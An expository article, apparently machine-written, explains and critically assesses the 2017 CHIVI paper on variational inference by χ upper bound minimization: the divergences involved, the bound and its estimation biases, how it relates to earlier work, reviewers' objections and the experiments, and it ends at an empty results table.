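# Dustin Tran and the CHIVI paper: variational inference by minimizing a χ upper bound

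## Why standard variational inference understates uncertainty

*Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (2017), by Adji Bousso Dieng, Dustin Tran, Rajesh Ranganath, John Paisley and David Blei, is a computational statistics paper about Bayesian inference, which describes unknown quantities by a probability distribution and revises that distribution using data. For most models of practical interest, the revised distribution cannot be computed exactly. The usual fast approximation, variational inference, tends to produce a distribution that is too narrow, so an analyst who relies on it will be surer of the answer than the data justify. Dieng and her colleagues propose an alternative, CHIVI (χ-divergence variational inference), which minimizes an upper bound and is designed to give wider distributions.

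The paper first appeared on arXiv on 1 November 2016, and its early versions were titled *The χ-Divergence for Approximate Inference*. Dieng and colleagues presented the final version as a poster at NeurIPS 2017, a major machine learning conference.

Tran is the second of the five authors. The paper does not list individual contributions, but it has some links to Tran's other research. Tran was first author of Edward, the software library the team used to run standard variational inference as a baseline. The paper also cites two earlier papers Tran co-wrote, one on expectation propagation (an older rival method, described below) and one on "operator variational inference", which replaces the usual objective in a different way. Tran later returned to uncertainty in deep learning, as a co-author of *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021) and first author of *Plex* (2022), which deals with the reliability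 of large pretrained models. According to a homepage from that period, Tran then worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind before leading the post-training team at xAI.

### Posteriors and divergences

A Bayesian model links observed data x to unknown quantities z. In a regression, for example, z might be the coefficients. The model supplies a joint probability p(x,z), which is easy to compute for any single value of z. What the analyst wants is the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns after seeing the data:

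p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x)

The denominator, called the marginal likelihood or model evidence, is hard to compute. It is the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over the unknowns. Computing it means integrating p(x,z) over every possible value of every unknown. With fifty unknowns, that is a fifty-dimensional integral, which rarely has a formula. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoid the integral by drawing a long series of values from the posterior, which can be accurate but slow.

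Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimization. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior. A divergence measures closeness. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. A very common family is the set of factorized approximations, which treat the unknowns as independent. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, trace this choice back to models of magnets in physics. Part of its appeal is computational, since the number of parameters to fit grows only in proportion to the number of unknowns.

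Most variational inference uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. Writing p for the posterior, and E with a subscript for an average over values drawn from that distribution, the two directions are:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)]

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)]

Standard variational inference minimizes KL(q‖p) for practical reasons. The average is over q, which is easy to sample from, and the unknown p(x) enters only as a constant that does not affect the search. Minimizing KL(q‖p) is therefore equivalent to maximizing a computable lower bound on log p(x), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Minimizing KL(p‖q) would require an average over the posterior, which is unknown.

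Dieng and colleagues build their method on a third measure, the χ²-divergence:

χ²(p‖q) = E_q[(p/q)²] − 1

The χ-divergence also averages over q, but its ratio has the posterior in the numerator, as in KL(p‖q). This changes which errors it penalizes most.

### Which errors each divergence penalizes

The table shows how much two small regions of possible values add to each divergence, leaving out the final −1 in the χ²-divergence. In the first region, the posterior has probability 0.001 and q has 0.1, so q gives too much probability to values that the data nearly rule out. In the second, the posterior has probability 0.1 and q has 0.001, so q gives almost no probability to values that the posterior allows.

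| Divergence | q extends too far (p = 0.001, q = 0.1) | q misses probability (p = 0.1, q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.46 | −0.005 |
| KL(p‖q) | −0.005 | 0.46 |
| χ² | 0.00001 | 10 |

In KL(q‖p), the region where q extends too far contributes about a hundred times more, in absolute terms, than the region q misses, because the divergence weights each region by q. A region where q is tiny therefore contributes little, however much posterior probability lies there. Where p is near zero and q is not, the logarithm of q/p is large and carries full weight. If p is exactly zero where q is positive, the divergence is infinite. Minimizing it therefore keeps q away from regions where the posterior is close to zero. If q can't match the posterior's shape, the q that minimizes the divergence is usually narrow enough to fit inside it.

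KL(p‖q) has the opposite effect because it weights each region by its posterior probability, which penalizes q for missing regions where the posterior has mass. The χ²-divergence does this more sharply, since its penalty grows with the ratio p/q instead of the ratio's logarithm. Dieng and colleagues call such mass-covering divergences "zero-avoiding". Minimizing them spreads q over all the regions the posterior allows, even if q also covers some that it does not.

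Expectation propagation (EP), which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, approximates the posterior one factor at a time. The posterior is a product of factors, typically one for each data point and one for the prior. EP replaces each factor with a simpler approximation, then refits these approximations one by one so that q matches the mean and variance of a distribution in which that one factor is exact. Matching these moments is the same as minimizing KL(p‖q) with that distribution as p. EP therefore tends to give wider approximations than standard variational inference. Dieng and colleagues present CHIVI as an alternative to EP.

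### An example with two unknowns

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a case that can be solved by hand. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian over two unknowns, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Its plot is a narrow ridge along the diagonal, where the two unknowns rise and fall together. The variance is 1.9 along the ridge and 0.1 across it. The approximation is a factorized Gaussian with the same variance v for both unknowns, so its plot is a round hill. Minimizing any of the three divergences centers the approximation correctly, so only v remains to be determined.

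For KL(q‖p), the part that depends on the approximation's variance v is v/0.19 − log v, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 0.19, so q shrinks to fit within the narrow ridge of p and has less than a fifth of the true variance. The value 0.19 is also the variance that one unknown would still have if the other were known exactly.

For KL(p‖q), the part that depends on v is log v + 1/v, which is smallest at v = 1.00. The approximation still lacks the correlation, but each unknown on its own has the right spread.

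The χ²-divergence is finite only if the integral of p²/q is, which requires v to exceed 0.95, half the posterior variance along the ridge. Standard variational inference gives v = 0.19, so its χ²-divergence from the posterior is infinite. Above that threshold, the divergence is smallest when 2v² − 3v + 0.19 = 0, which gives v ≈ 1.43. The χ²-divergence there is 1.88, compared with 4.26 for the approximation with the correct variances.

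| Divergence minimized | Variance of each unknown | Nominal 95% interval | Posterior probability inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.19 | ±0.85 | 61% |
| KL(p‖q) | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 95% |
| χ² | 1.43 | ±2.35 | 98% |

Minimizing the χ²-divergence thus overestimates uncertainty instead of underestimating it, which looks like a good trade in this example. The standard estimate is too small by a factor of five, while the χ² estimate is too large by less than 50%. An interval that is somewhat too wide will often do less harm than one that misses the true value two times in five.

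In this example, the χ²-divergence overestimates the variance by more as the number of unknowns grows. If every variance is still 1 and every correlation 0.9, but there are ten unknowns, standard variational inference gives each a variance of 0.11 and the χ²-divergence gives about 5.0. With a hundred unknowns, they give 0.10 and more than 45. The ridge gets longer with each added unknown, and a round q has to be wide enough in every direction to cover its ends. Real posteriors are seldom correlated so strongly and evenly, but the calculation shows that the χ²-divergence doesn't always give the more accurate variance. Dieng and colleagues report more accurate variances in their experiments, but they also describe their approximations as "overdispersed", meaning too spread out, which is the safer description of what minimizing the χ²-divergence produces.

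### What a factorized approximation can and cannot match

In the example, KL(p‖q) seems to come out best. That depends on what the analyst wants to know. Margossian and colleagues consider three measures of uncertainty:

- the marginal variances, which describe the spread of each unknown on its own;
- the marginal precisions, the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which for a Gaussian describe how tightly each unknown is pinned down once the others are known; and
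- the generalized variance, the determinant of the covariance matrix, which describes the overall volume of the distribution and, for Gaussians, rises and falls with its entropy.

They prove that if the posterior has any correlations, a factorized approximation can match at most one of the three measures. The theorem requires no Gaussian assumptions and holds for any method of choosing q. In the two-variable example, the posterior's generalized variance is 0.19. The approximation with correct variances has a generalized variance of 1, more than five times too large, because it ignores the correlation that concentrates the posterior along a ridge. The approximation from KL(q‖p) has the right precisions but a generalized variance of 0.036, about five times too small. Matching the generalized variance would require a variance of about 0.44 for each unknown, which would make both the variances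 and the precisions wrong.

One step of their argument also shows which part of the variance is missing. The total variance of an unknown is the variance that remains once the others are known plus the variance of its expected value as the others change. In the example, these are 0.19 and 0.81. When the posterior is Gaussian, a factorized q fitted by minimizing KL(q‖p) captures only the first part.

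*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that for Gaussian posteriors, the factorized KL(q‖p) solution never overstates a variance, and understates at least one whenever the unknowns are correlated. It also shows that when all pairs of unknowns share the same correlation, the error in entropy per unknown shrinks to zero as the number of unknowns grows, even though every variance remains too small by a constant factor. With a correlation of 0.9, each estimated variance approaches a tenth of its true value. The approximation may therefore suit physicists who want the entropy of a large system, but it doesn't suit a statistician who wants an interval for one coefficient.

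Margossian and colleagues rank divergences by the variances they produce when both distributions are Gaussian and q is factorized. The ranking includes the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that runs from KL(q‖p) at α = 0 to KL(p‖q) at α = 1. As α rises, none of the fitted variances falls and at least one increases. Exactly one value of α between 0 and 1 matches the entropy, but it depends on the number of unknowns and their correlations, so no fixed setting works in general. The χ²-divergence is the case α = 2, which their theorem does not cover, although the 1.43 in the example is consistent with the trend continuing past α = 1.

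Replacing KL(q‖p) with another divergence does not always widen the approximation. Chen, Nott and Tan (2025), in *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, analyzed divergences that compare the slopes of the two log densities, averaged over q. For Gaussian posteriors and factorized approximations, these divergences understate the variances more than KL(q‖p) does, and one of them can shrink a variance to zero.

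### Where the argument stops

All of these results concern a q that cannot match the posterior exactly. If the family contains the posterior, every divergence discussed here has the same optimum, the posterior itself. Chen and colleagues note, for instance, that a Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix recovers a Gaussian posterior exactly under KL(q‖p) and under the divergences they study. The narrowness of q therefore depends on both the divergence and the family, and a richer family is another way to fix it. But a richer family has more parameters to fit. A full covariance matrix for a thousand unknowns, for example, has about half a million.

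The theory is guaranteed to hold only in the Gaussian case, though it is still a guide in others. Margossian and Saul found that standard variational inference understated variances on average in their non-Gaussian examples, but not every variance. Margossian and colleagues tested their ranking on six models, one of them Gaussian. The ranking by entropy held in all six, but the ranking by variance failed in two hierarchical models and a model of changing volatility.

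A wider approximation can also be worse. Suppose the posterior has two separate peaks, at −5 and 5, each with variance 1 and half the probability, and q is a single Gaussian. Minimizing KL(q‖p) fits q to one of the peaks. Minimizing KL(p‖q) gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, which places about 44% of q's probability between −3 and 3, where the posterior has about 2%. This wider q has the correct overall spread, but most predictions from it would rest on values that the data rule out. Dieng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when a posterior has several modes and the approximation has only one, concentrating on a single mode may predict better than spreading over all of them.

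## The upper bound and the algorithm that minimizes it

Like KL(q‖p), the χ²-divergence depends on the unknown p(x), so an algorithm can't minimize it directly. The ELBO solves this problem for KL(q‖p) because it equals log p(x) minus that divergence. For the χ²-divergence, Dieng and colleagues find a counterpart that is an upper bound on log p(x) instead of a lower bound.

### Deriving the bound

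The derivation uses the importance weight, w = p(x,z)/q(z), which is easy to compute for any value of z drawn from q. Since p(x,z) = p(x) p(z|x), the weight is p(x) times the ratio of the posterior to q. Squaring it and averaging over q gives

E_q[w²] = p(x)² E_q[(p(z|x)/q(z))²]

By definition, the average on the right is 1 plus the χ²-divergence, so

E_q[w²] = p(x)² (1 + χ²(p‖q))

Taking half the logarithm of both sides gives

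½ log E_q[w²] = log p(x) + ½ log(1 + χ²(p‖q))

The left side is the χ upper bound, or CUBO. The divergence is never negative, so the CUBO is never below log p(x), and the two are equal only when q is the posterior. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, the q that minimizes the CUBO also minimizes the χ²-divergence.

The paper's appendix gives this derivation correctly, but the equation in the main text also sets E_q[w²] equal to 1 + χ², which is true only if p(x) = 1. In the NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (2017), two of the three reviewers questioned the equation, but the final version still contains the error.

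*f-Divergence Variational Inference* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2020) gives a shorter proof that also covers the ELBO. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the average of w under q is p(x). Applying the inequality to the square, which increases with w, gives an upper bound on p(x), and applying it to the negative logarithm, which decreases with w, gives the ELBO.

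### The sandwich theorem

Nothing in the argument depends on squaring in particular. Dieng and colleagues define a bound for each order n:

CUBO_n = (1/n) log E_q[wⁿ]

The CHIVI paper's sandwich theorem states that log p(x) is at least the ELBO and at most CUBO_n for every n ≥ 1. It also states that CUBO_n never decreases as n increases and tends to the ELBO as n goes to 0.

CUBO_n grows with n by Lyapunov's inequality. If m is smaller than n, then wⁿ is a convex function of wᵐ, so Jensen's inequality gives (E_q[wᵐ])^(1/m) ≤ (E_q[wⁿ])^(1/n), and taking logarithms gives CUBO_m ≤ CUBO_n. At n = 1, the average of w is the integral of p(x,z) over z, which is p(x), as long as q gives some probability to every value of z that the posterior does. CUBO_1 is therefore log p(x), and higher orders lie on or above it. When n is close to 0, wⁿ is approximately 1 + n log w, so the logarithm of its average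 is approximately n E_q[log w], and dividing by n leaves the ELBO.

The example from the previous section, with two unknowns of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shows how wide the sandwich can be. Suppose log p(x) is 0. The best factorized approximation under standard variational inference has an ELBO of −0.83, and the best one under the χ²-divergence has a CUBO of 0.53. Together they place p(x) between 0.44 and 1.70, when its true value is 1. Other orders give different upper bounds:

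| Order n | Fitted variance of each unknown | Best CUBO_n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 0.91 |

As n approaches 1, the bound gets closer to log p(x) and the fitted variance gets closer to the true variance. Dieng and colleagues therefore suggest keeping n near 1 when the goal is a precise estimate of log p(x). But CUBO_1 is the same for every suitable q, so for n just above 1 the bound hardly changes as q changes, which makes it hard to optimize.

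The ELBO and the CUBO also need separate approximations, so an analyst who wants both bounds has to run two optimizations. The q that gives the best ELBO has an infinite CUBO because it is too narrow, and the q that gives the best CUBO has an ELBO of about −5.4.

The upper bound also loosens faster than the lower bound as the number of unknowns grows. With ten unknowns and the same correlations, the best ELBO is −1.7 and the best CUBO is 7.5, so the upper limit on p(x) is nearly 1,900 times the true value. A richer family of approximations would tighten both bounds, but with a factorized q the upper bound can be too loose to be useful for comparing models.

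### Why n = 2

Dieng and colleagues use n = 2 in their experiments because of its connection to importance sampling, a standard way to estimate p(x). The method draws S values of z from q and averages their weights. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is

(E_q[w²] − p(x)²) / S = p(x)² χ²(p‖q) / S

Minimizing the χ²-divergence therefore gives the best q in the family for importance sampling. In the example, the standard solution would give an estimate of p(x) with infinite variance. With 1,000 samples from the χ² solution, the estimate's standard error would be about 4%.

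This connection also limits how much the CUBO adds to a direct estimate of log p(x). With the same 1,000 samples, the CUBO would have a standard error of about 0.06, compared with about 0.04 for the direct estimate. At least in this example, the upper bound is harder to estimate than the quantity it bounds, so it is more useful for fitting q than for measuring the evidence once q is fitted.

### The problem with estimating a logarithm

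In most models, E_q[w²] has no closed form, so an algorithm has to estimate it from samples. The obvious estimate of the CUBO is half the logarithm of the average of w² over S samples. The average is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low in expectation. The logarithm is concave, so an average that is too small lowers it more than an average that is too large by the same amount raises it.

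Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, had analyzed this bias for a family of bounds that includes the CUBO. They prove that for upper bounds the expected estimate equals the ELBO with one sample and rises toward the true bound as samples are added. The bias therefore shrinks with sample size, although Reviewer 2 at NIPS wrote that it grows. With one sample, the estimate is half the logarithm of w², which is log w, and the average of log w is the ELBO. In the two-variable example, a one-sample estimate of the best CUBO would average −5.4, although the CUBO is 0.53 and log p(x) is 0.

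More samples help, but there is no general rule for how many are enough. Li and Turner computed estimates for 100 test images under a variational autoencoder, a neural network that models each image as generated from a few unknowns. They used 5 and 50 samples per image and orders from n = 1 to n = 501, in the CUBO's numbering. The estimates were below a reference value for log p(x) computed with 5,000 samples, so even a nominal upper bound of very high order was acting as a lower bound.

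The bias does little harm to a lower bound, since an estimate that is too low on average still lies below log p(x) on average. According to *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026), work from 2023 showed that the biased estimator of Li and Turner's bound corresponds to a valid lower bound of its own. But if an estimate of an upper bound is too low on average, it may fall below log p(x). Worse, an algorithm that minimizes the estimated CUBO can lower it by finding a q whose samples miss the large weights, without bringing q closer to the posterior.

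### Minimizing the exponential of the bound

Dieng and colleagues avoid the logarithm by minimizing

L = exp(n · CUBO_n) = E_q[wⁿ]

The exponential function is increasing, so the same q minimizes both L and CUBO_n. But L is a plain average, so a sample average estimates it without bias for any number of samples. The same is true of its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest as the parameters of q change.

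The paper gives two ways to estimate the gradient. The score-function form averages (1 − n) wⁿ ∇log q(z), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to q's parameters. When n = 2, a step that lowers L raises q's probability at the sampled values, most of all where the weight is large, meaning where q has too little probability. In the reparameterization form, each sample is a smooth function of the parameters and fixed random noise, and the estimate averages n wⁿ ∇log w. This form requires continuous unknowns, but its estimates usually vary less.

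Each iteration of CHIVI has four steps:

1. Draw S values of z from q, and a minibatch of M data points from the full N.
2. Compute the log weight of each z as the log prior, plus N/M times the minibatch's log-likelihood, minus log q(z). (The printed algorithm omits the logarithm on the likelihood.)
3. Subtract the largest log weight from all of them and exponentiate, so that the largest weight becomes 1.
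4. Raise the weights to the power n, compute the gradient and move the parameters of q, using step sizes that shrink over time.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm uses the score-function gradient, but Dieng and colleagues write in the appendix that they used reparameterization in their experiments. Code that follows the printed algorithm therefore doesn't reproduce their experimental method.

The unbiasedness applies only to the fitting. To report a CUBO afterwards, an analyst must still take the logarithm of a sample average, which brings back the downward bias. The upper bound in a reported sandwich estimate is therefore reliable only with enough samples.

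### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

Step 3 is needed because the weights can be extremely small. If log p(x) is −1,000, then w² is around e^−2000, which a computer rounds to zero. But the largest weight in the batch, which step 3 divides by, depends on the same samples as the gradient. The rescaled gradient is therefore biased, and the number of samples matters again. Dividing by a fixed constant would not cause this bias, because it would only change the step size.

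With a single sample, the rescaled weight is always 1. The score-function update then averages to zero, so q moves randomly. The reparameterization update is worse because, on average, it moves q in a direction that lowers the ELBO, away from the posterior. Larger batches reduce the problem but don't remove it. The single-sample case shows that convergence can't be guaranteed for every batch size, although Dieng and colleagues write that stochastic optimization theory still guarantees it with this rescaling.

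Minibatches cause a separate problem. Scaling up a minibatch's log-likelihood gives an unbiased estimate of the full log-likelihood, which is enough for the ELBO. CHIVI exponentiates that estimate, and because the estimate is noisy, the result is too large on average. Suppose there are 1,000 data points, the minibatch has 100, and the log-likelihoods of single points have a standard deviation of 0.1. The scaled estimate then has a standard deviation of about 10. If the noise is roughly normal, the noise multiplies the average of w² by about e^200.

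A constant factor would not affect the optimum, but this one is larger for values of z where the minibatch estimates vary more, so the algorithm fits q to a distorted version of the posterior that gives those values extra probability. The minibatch objective is still an upper bound on L on average, but its minimum is in a different place. Li and Turner use the same substitution for large datasets. They note that, outside the KL case, their bound does not split into a separate term for each data point, and they leave the combined effect of the two approximations to future work.

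Even an unbiased gradient estimate can be very noisy. In the two-variable example, L is infinite if the variance of q is below 0.95, yet any batch of samples gives a finite estimate. Between 0.95 and 1.425, L is finite but the variance of its estimate is infinite. The optimum is at 1.434, just above this range. An optimizer that starts with a narrow q would have to cross both ranges to get there.

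Li and Turner's autoencoder shows the same tendency in a larger model. In one of their plots, the largest of 50 normalized weights made up more than 75% of the total. Squaring the weights, as CHIVI does, would raise that share to at least 90%, so one sample would determine most of the update. Dieng and colleagues acknowledge that their gradients can have high variance. Reviewer 1 thought the problem deserved much more than the two lines it received at the end of the paper.

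### How much of this was new

Li and Turner posted their paper in February 2016, nine months before the first version of the CHIVI paper. Their variational Rényi bound is

L_α = (1/(1 − α)) log E_q[w^(1−α)]

Setting α = 1 − n gives CUBO_n exactly, so the bound that Dieng and colleagues minimize is Li and Turner's bound at α = −1. (Li and Turner's α runs in the opposite direction from that of Margossian and colleagues, for whom α = 2 corresponds to the χ²-divergence.) Li and Turner also prove that their bound never rises as α increases, and they suggest sandwiching the marginal likelihood between bounds with positive and negative α, but they did not pursue the idea.

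Dieng and colleagues call Li and Turner's work the closest related work and argue that theirs complements it. Li and Turner start from a divergence from q to the posterior, which is not valid when α is negative. Dieng and colleagues reverse the arguments, which makes the objective a proper divergence, and compare this with how EP reverses the KL divergence.

Reviewer 2 found this a "relatively smaller distinction than claimed". Within the Rényi family, replacing α with 1 − α already reverses the arguments, and the resulting bounds are identical. Reversing the KL divergence leads to a completely different kind of algorithm, whereas both papers use sampled gradients and reparameterization. The reviewer called the exponentiated objective a "valuable addition" because it handles upper bounds in a principled way, but worried that it would cause high variance or numerical instability.

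The reviewer's judgment seems right about the mathematics, but the addition is smaller in practice than in theory. Li and Turner's gradient divides each powered weight by the sum over the batch, and CHIVI's rescaling divides it by the largest. If both methods use reparameterization and the same samples, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Dieng and colleagues report using both rescaling and reparameterization in practice. The unbiased gradient is their clearest theoretical advance over Li and Turner, but the rescaling gives up much of that advance.

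In *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Undirected Graphical Models*, Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) derived the same bound from the fact that the variance of an importance sampling estimate can't be negative. They applied it to the partition function, the constant that makes a model's probabilities sum to one and plays the same role as p(x). They warned that sampling would tend to underestimate this constant if q started far from the target, especially when the target had sharp or multiple peaks.

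Kuleshov and Ermon also took the logarithm of a sample average, and reported that the bias this introduces caused no problems in practice. For cases where it might, they offered an alternative to exponentiating. It uses the inequality log y ≤ ay − log a − 1, which holds for any positive a, with equality when a = 1/y. Replacing the logarithm with the right-hand side, and adjusting a along with q, gives unbiased gradients while keeping the objective on a logarithmic scale.

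Their setting also avoids a limitation of CHIVI that Reviewer 3 raised. Analysts often use the ELBO both to fit q and to tune a model's settings, since raising a lower bound on log p(x) tends to favor settings that explain the data better. Minimizing an upper bound over those settings would favor models that explain the data worse. Li and Turner had already warned that this "performs disastrously" in maximum-likelihood estimation. In Kuleshov and Ermon's models, the log partition function is subtracted in the log-likelihood, so an upper bound on the partition function gives a lower bound on the likelihood, and a single objective can train both the model and q. CHIVI has no such objective, and Dieng and colleagues chose the model's settings for Gaussian process classification by grid search.

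## What the authors' experiments found

Dieng and colleagues tested CHIVI on probit regression, Gaussian process classification and a model of where basketball players shoot from. The first two experiments measured how often the fitted model misclassified new cases. Only the basketball experiment compared CHIVI's uncertainty estimates with a trusted reference, so it is the one direct test of the claim that CHIVI estimates variances more accurately.

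### Probit regression

Probit regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The cumulative normal curve, Φ, turns the sum into a probability. The weights are the unknowns. The team used four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning benchmarks. They split each one at random 50 times, fitting the model to 90% of the data and measuring its error on the other 10%. The table shows the average error in percent.

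| Dataset | Standard variational inference | EP | CHIVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 23.5 ± 0.6 | 23.4 ± 0.6 | 22.2 ± 4.8 |
| Ionosphere | 12.3 ± 0.8 | 12.4 ± 0.8 | 11.6 ± 5 |
| Madelon | 45.7 ± 0.5 | 44.5 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 2.9 |
| Covertype | 15.7 ± 1 | 15.5 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 1.4 |

CHIVI has the lowest average error on every dataset except Madelon, where EP does better. But each of its leads is smaller than the standard deviation of its own error. On Pima, a set of diabetes records, CHIVI's average error is 1.2 percentage points lower than EP's, and its standard deviation is 4.8 points.

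The ± figures also seem to be on two different scales. Pima has 768 records, so each test set has about 77, and chance alone would give the error rate a standard deviation of about 4.8 points from one split to the next. That matches CHIVI's figure but is eight times its rivals' figures. Dividing 4.8 by the square root of 50 gives 0.7, so the rivals' figures are probably standard errors of the average. Ionosphere and Madelon show the same pattern. Converting CHIVI's figures to standard errors makes its results look a little better, but its lead on Pima is still only about 1.4 standard errors, and no difference between CHIVI and a rival on these three datasets reaches two.

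The mismatch probably arose because Dieng and colleagues reused published figures for the competing methods. Those figures for Pima, Ionosphere and Madelon are identical, including the ± values, to the ones Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues published in *Black-box α-divergence Minimization* (2015). Dieng and colleagues don't say that they reused them, and they write in a footnote that they ran standard variational inference with Edward. If they did reuse them, the comparison mixes results from different random splits and training settings, and the "EP" column comes from a sampling-based approximation to EP, in which all data points share one approximate factor, rather than from EP itself. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues concluded from their own table that all the methods gave "very similar results".

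### Why test error is a weak check on variance

Even a clear win on test error would reveal little about variance. Suppose q is Gaussian and, for a new case, the weighted sum has mean m and variance s² under q. The predicted probability of a "yes" is then

Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

A larger variance moves this probability toward one half but never past it. If m is 1, a variance of 0.19 gives a probability of 82% and a variance of 1.43 gives 74%, so the model predicts "yes" either way. The error rate therefore depends only on the mean of q, and the same holds for two-class Gaussian process classification with a Gaussian q. Changing the divergence can shift the mean, and the experiments test the effect of that shift, but they can't show whether the variance is right.

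Reviewer 3 made a milder version of this objection, calling the classification evidence "a little weak" because the outputs are discrete. The reviewer suggested regression with Bayesian neural networks, scored by test log-likelihood, or active learning, in which an algorithm's uncertainty determines which data to collect next. The final paper includes neither.

Test log-likelihood is the average log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it depends on variance. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues reported it alongside the error rates. On Madelon, standard variational inference and their EP-like method differ by only 1.2 points in error, but their log-likelihoods are −0.953 and −0.799. Giving both classes a probability of one half would score −0.693, so both methods were badly overconfident, standard variational inference more so. On Pima and Ionosphere, the two methods'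 log-likelihoods agree to three decimal places, which suggests that a wider approximation had little to correct on those datasets. CHIVI was therefore most likely to show a benefit on Madelon, but Dieng and colleagues reported only the error rate there.

### The sandwich plots

Dieng and colleagues also plotted the ELBO and the CUBO during training for the same probit model, using the UCI datasets Ionosphere and Heart and synthetic data for which they knew the true log p(x). On the synthetic data, the gap between the two curves became small after about 100 iterations, and Reviewer 3 accepted that the bounds contained the true value. In further simulations in the appendix, the gap narrowed as n fell from 4 to 2 to 1.5, as the sandwich theorem predicts.

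On the real datasets, the plots show that both estimates stabilize and how far apart they end up. They don't show whether log p(x) lies between them, because nobody computed it. This is a real gap in the evidence, since a CUBO estimated from samples is biased downward and could fall below log p(x). Only the synthetic case can reveal this failure, although the paper presents its use of real data as an advance on earlier sandwich estimates, which relied on slower sampling methods and simulated data. The real datasets are small enough that a long sampling run could have supplied a reference value.

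The plots are also hard to use as evidence about the size of p(x). Their vertical axes are labeled "objective" and cover only single-digit values, and the caption doesn't explain the scale. Random guessing would give the labels of Ionosphere's 351 cases a log probability of −243, so the plotted values are almost certainly not log p(x) for the whole dataset.

Dieng and colleagues recommend the sandwich for choosing between models, but Reviewer 3 objected that no experiment showed it working for this purpose. The final version still has no such experiment. In it, the authors propose a rule called maximum entropy model selection but leave it to future work. The rule picks a value for each model's evidence within its bounds so that the models' resulting probabilities are as even as possible.

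For example, suppose that two models start out equally likely and that log p(x) is between −100 and −95 for the first. If it is between −97 and −90 for the second, the ranges overlap, and the rule gives each model a probability of 50%. If the second range is −93 to −90, the rule uses −95 and −93, which gives the second model a probability of 88%. This cautious rule favors a model only when the bounds are tight enough to separate the two.

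### Gaussian process classification

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that controls how smooth they are. In classification, the function's value at each input determines the probability of each class. Dieng and colleagues used a factorized Gaussian approximation and measured CHIVI's error by tenfold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each part after fitting to the other nine. They compared CHIVI with EP and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the posterior at its peak. Errors are again in percent.

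| Dataset | Laplace | EP | CHIVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs | 2 | 2 | 3 ± 3 |
| Sonar | 15.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 ± 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 8.4 | 8 ± 4 | 6.9 ± 3.4 |

The text says that CHIVI does as well as or better than both competing methods on all the datasets. The table's caption says "most datasets", which is more accurate because CHIVI's average error is higher on Crabs, by about two crabs in 200. Its lead on Ionosphere is similarly small, about four cases in 351.

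The paper's most striking result is on the Sonar dataset, where CHIVI misclassifies about 11 of 208 sonar echoes, compared with 29 for EP. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to the approximation method either. The team took the other methods' figures from the best results in two earlier papers, Kuss and Rasmussen's *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (2005) and a 2003 workshop paper by Kim and Ghahramani, but chose CHIVI's kernel settings by grid search. Reviewer 3 asked what criterion the search used and guessed that it was cross-validation error. The team didn't state the criterion in the final version. If the guess is right and the search used the same ten folds as the final evaluation, CHIVI's error rates are too low, because each is the best of several tries.

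On the Ionosphere dataset, which appears in both classification experiments, the choice of model affected error more than the choice of inference method. CHIVI's error was 11.6% with probit regression and 6.9% with a Gaussian process. Within either model, the best and worst methods differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The table does not include standard variational inference, although the introduction says that CHIVI outperforms it on Gaussian process classification. The experiments section says that standard variational inference "fails" for this model class because the usual approximation has heavier tails than the posterior. The paper cites 2014 work by Hensman and colleagues as showing unstable optimization and a poor approximation. Reviewer 3 asked whether standard variational inference really fails or is just less accurate than Laplace and EP, but the wording did not change.

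Variational inference seems to be less accurate for Gaussian process classification, but its objective doesn't break down. With the usual likelihoods, KL(q‖p) is finite for any Gaussian q with a positive variance in every direction. *Nested Expectation Propagation for Gaussian Process Classification with a Multinomial Probit Likelihood* (2012) compared several methods on problems with multiple classes. The variational method produced usable predictions but had the lowest classification accuracy. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) still used variational inference for such models because it was simple and easy to implement.

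Dieng and colleagues could have tested variance directly here too. Kuss and Rasmussen's *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (2005) compared Laplace and EP with a long sampling run and found EP "surprisingly accurate". Dieng and colleagues made that kind of comparison only for the basketball data.

### Basketball shots

The basketball experiment used a Cox process, a model for points scattered in space with an unknown, varying density. The points were more than 150,000 shots, made and missed, by 308 players in the 2015–16 NBA season. Each player has a separate intensity surface, which gives the expected density of shots at each spot on the court. The logarithm of that surface follows a Gaussian process, so nearby spots have similar intensities.

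Dieng and colleagues fitted the model with CHIVI and with standard variational inference, then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and treated its results as exact. The table gives the average absolute difference from HMC in the estimated uncertainty for four players.

| Player | CHIVI | Standard variational inference |
|---|---|---|
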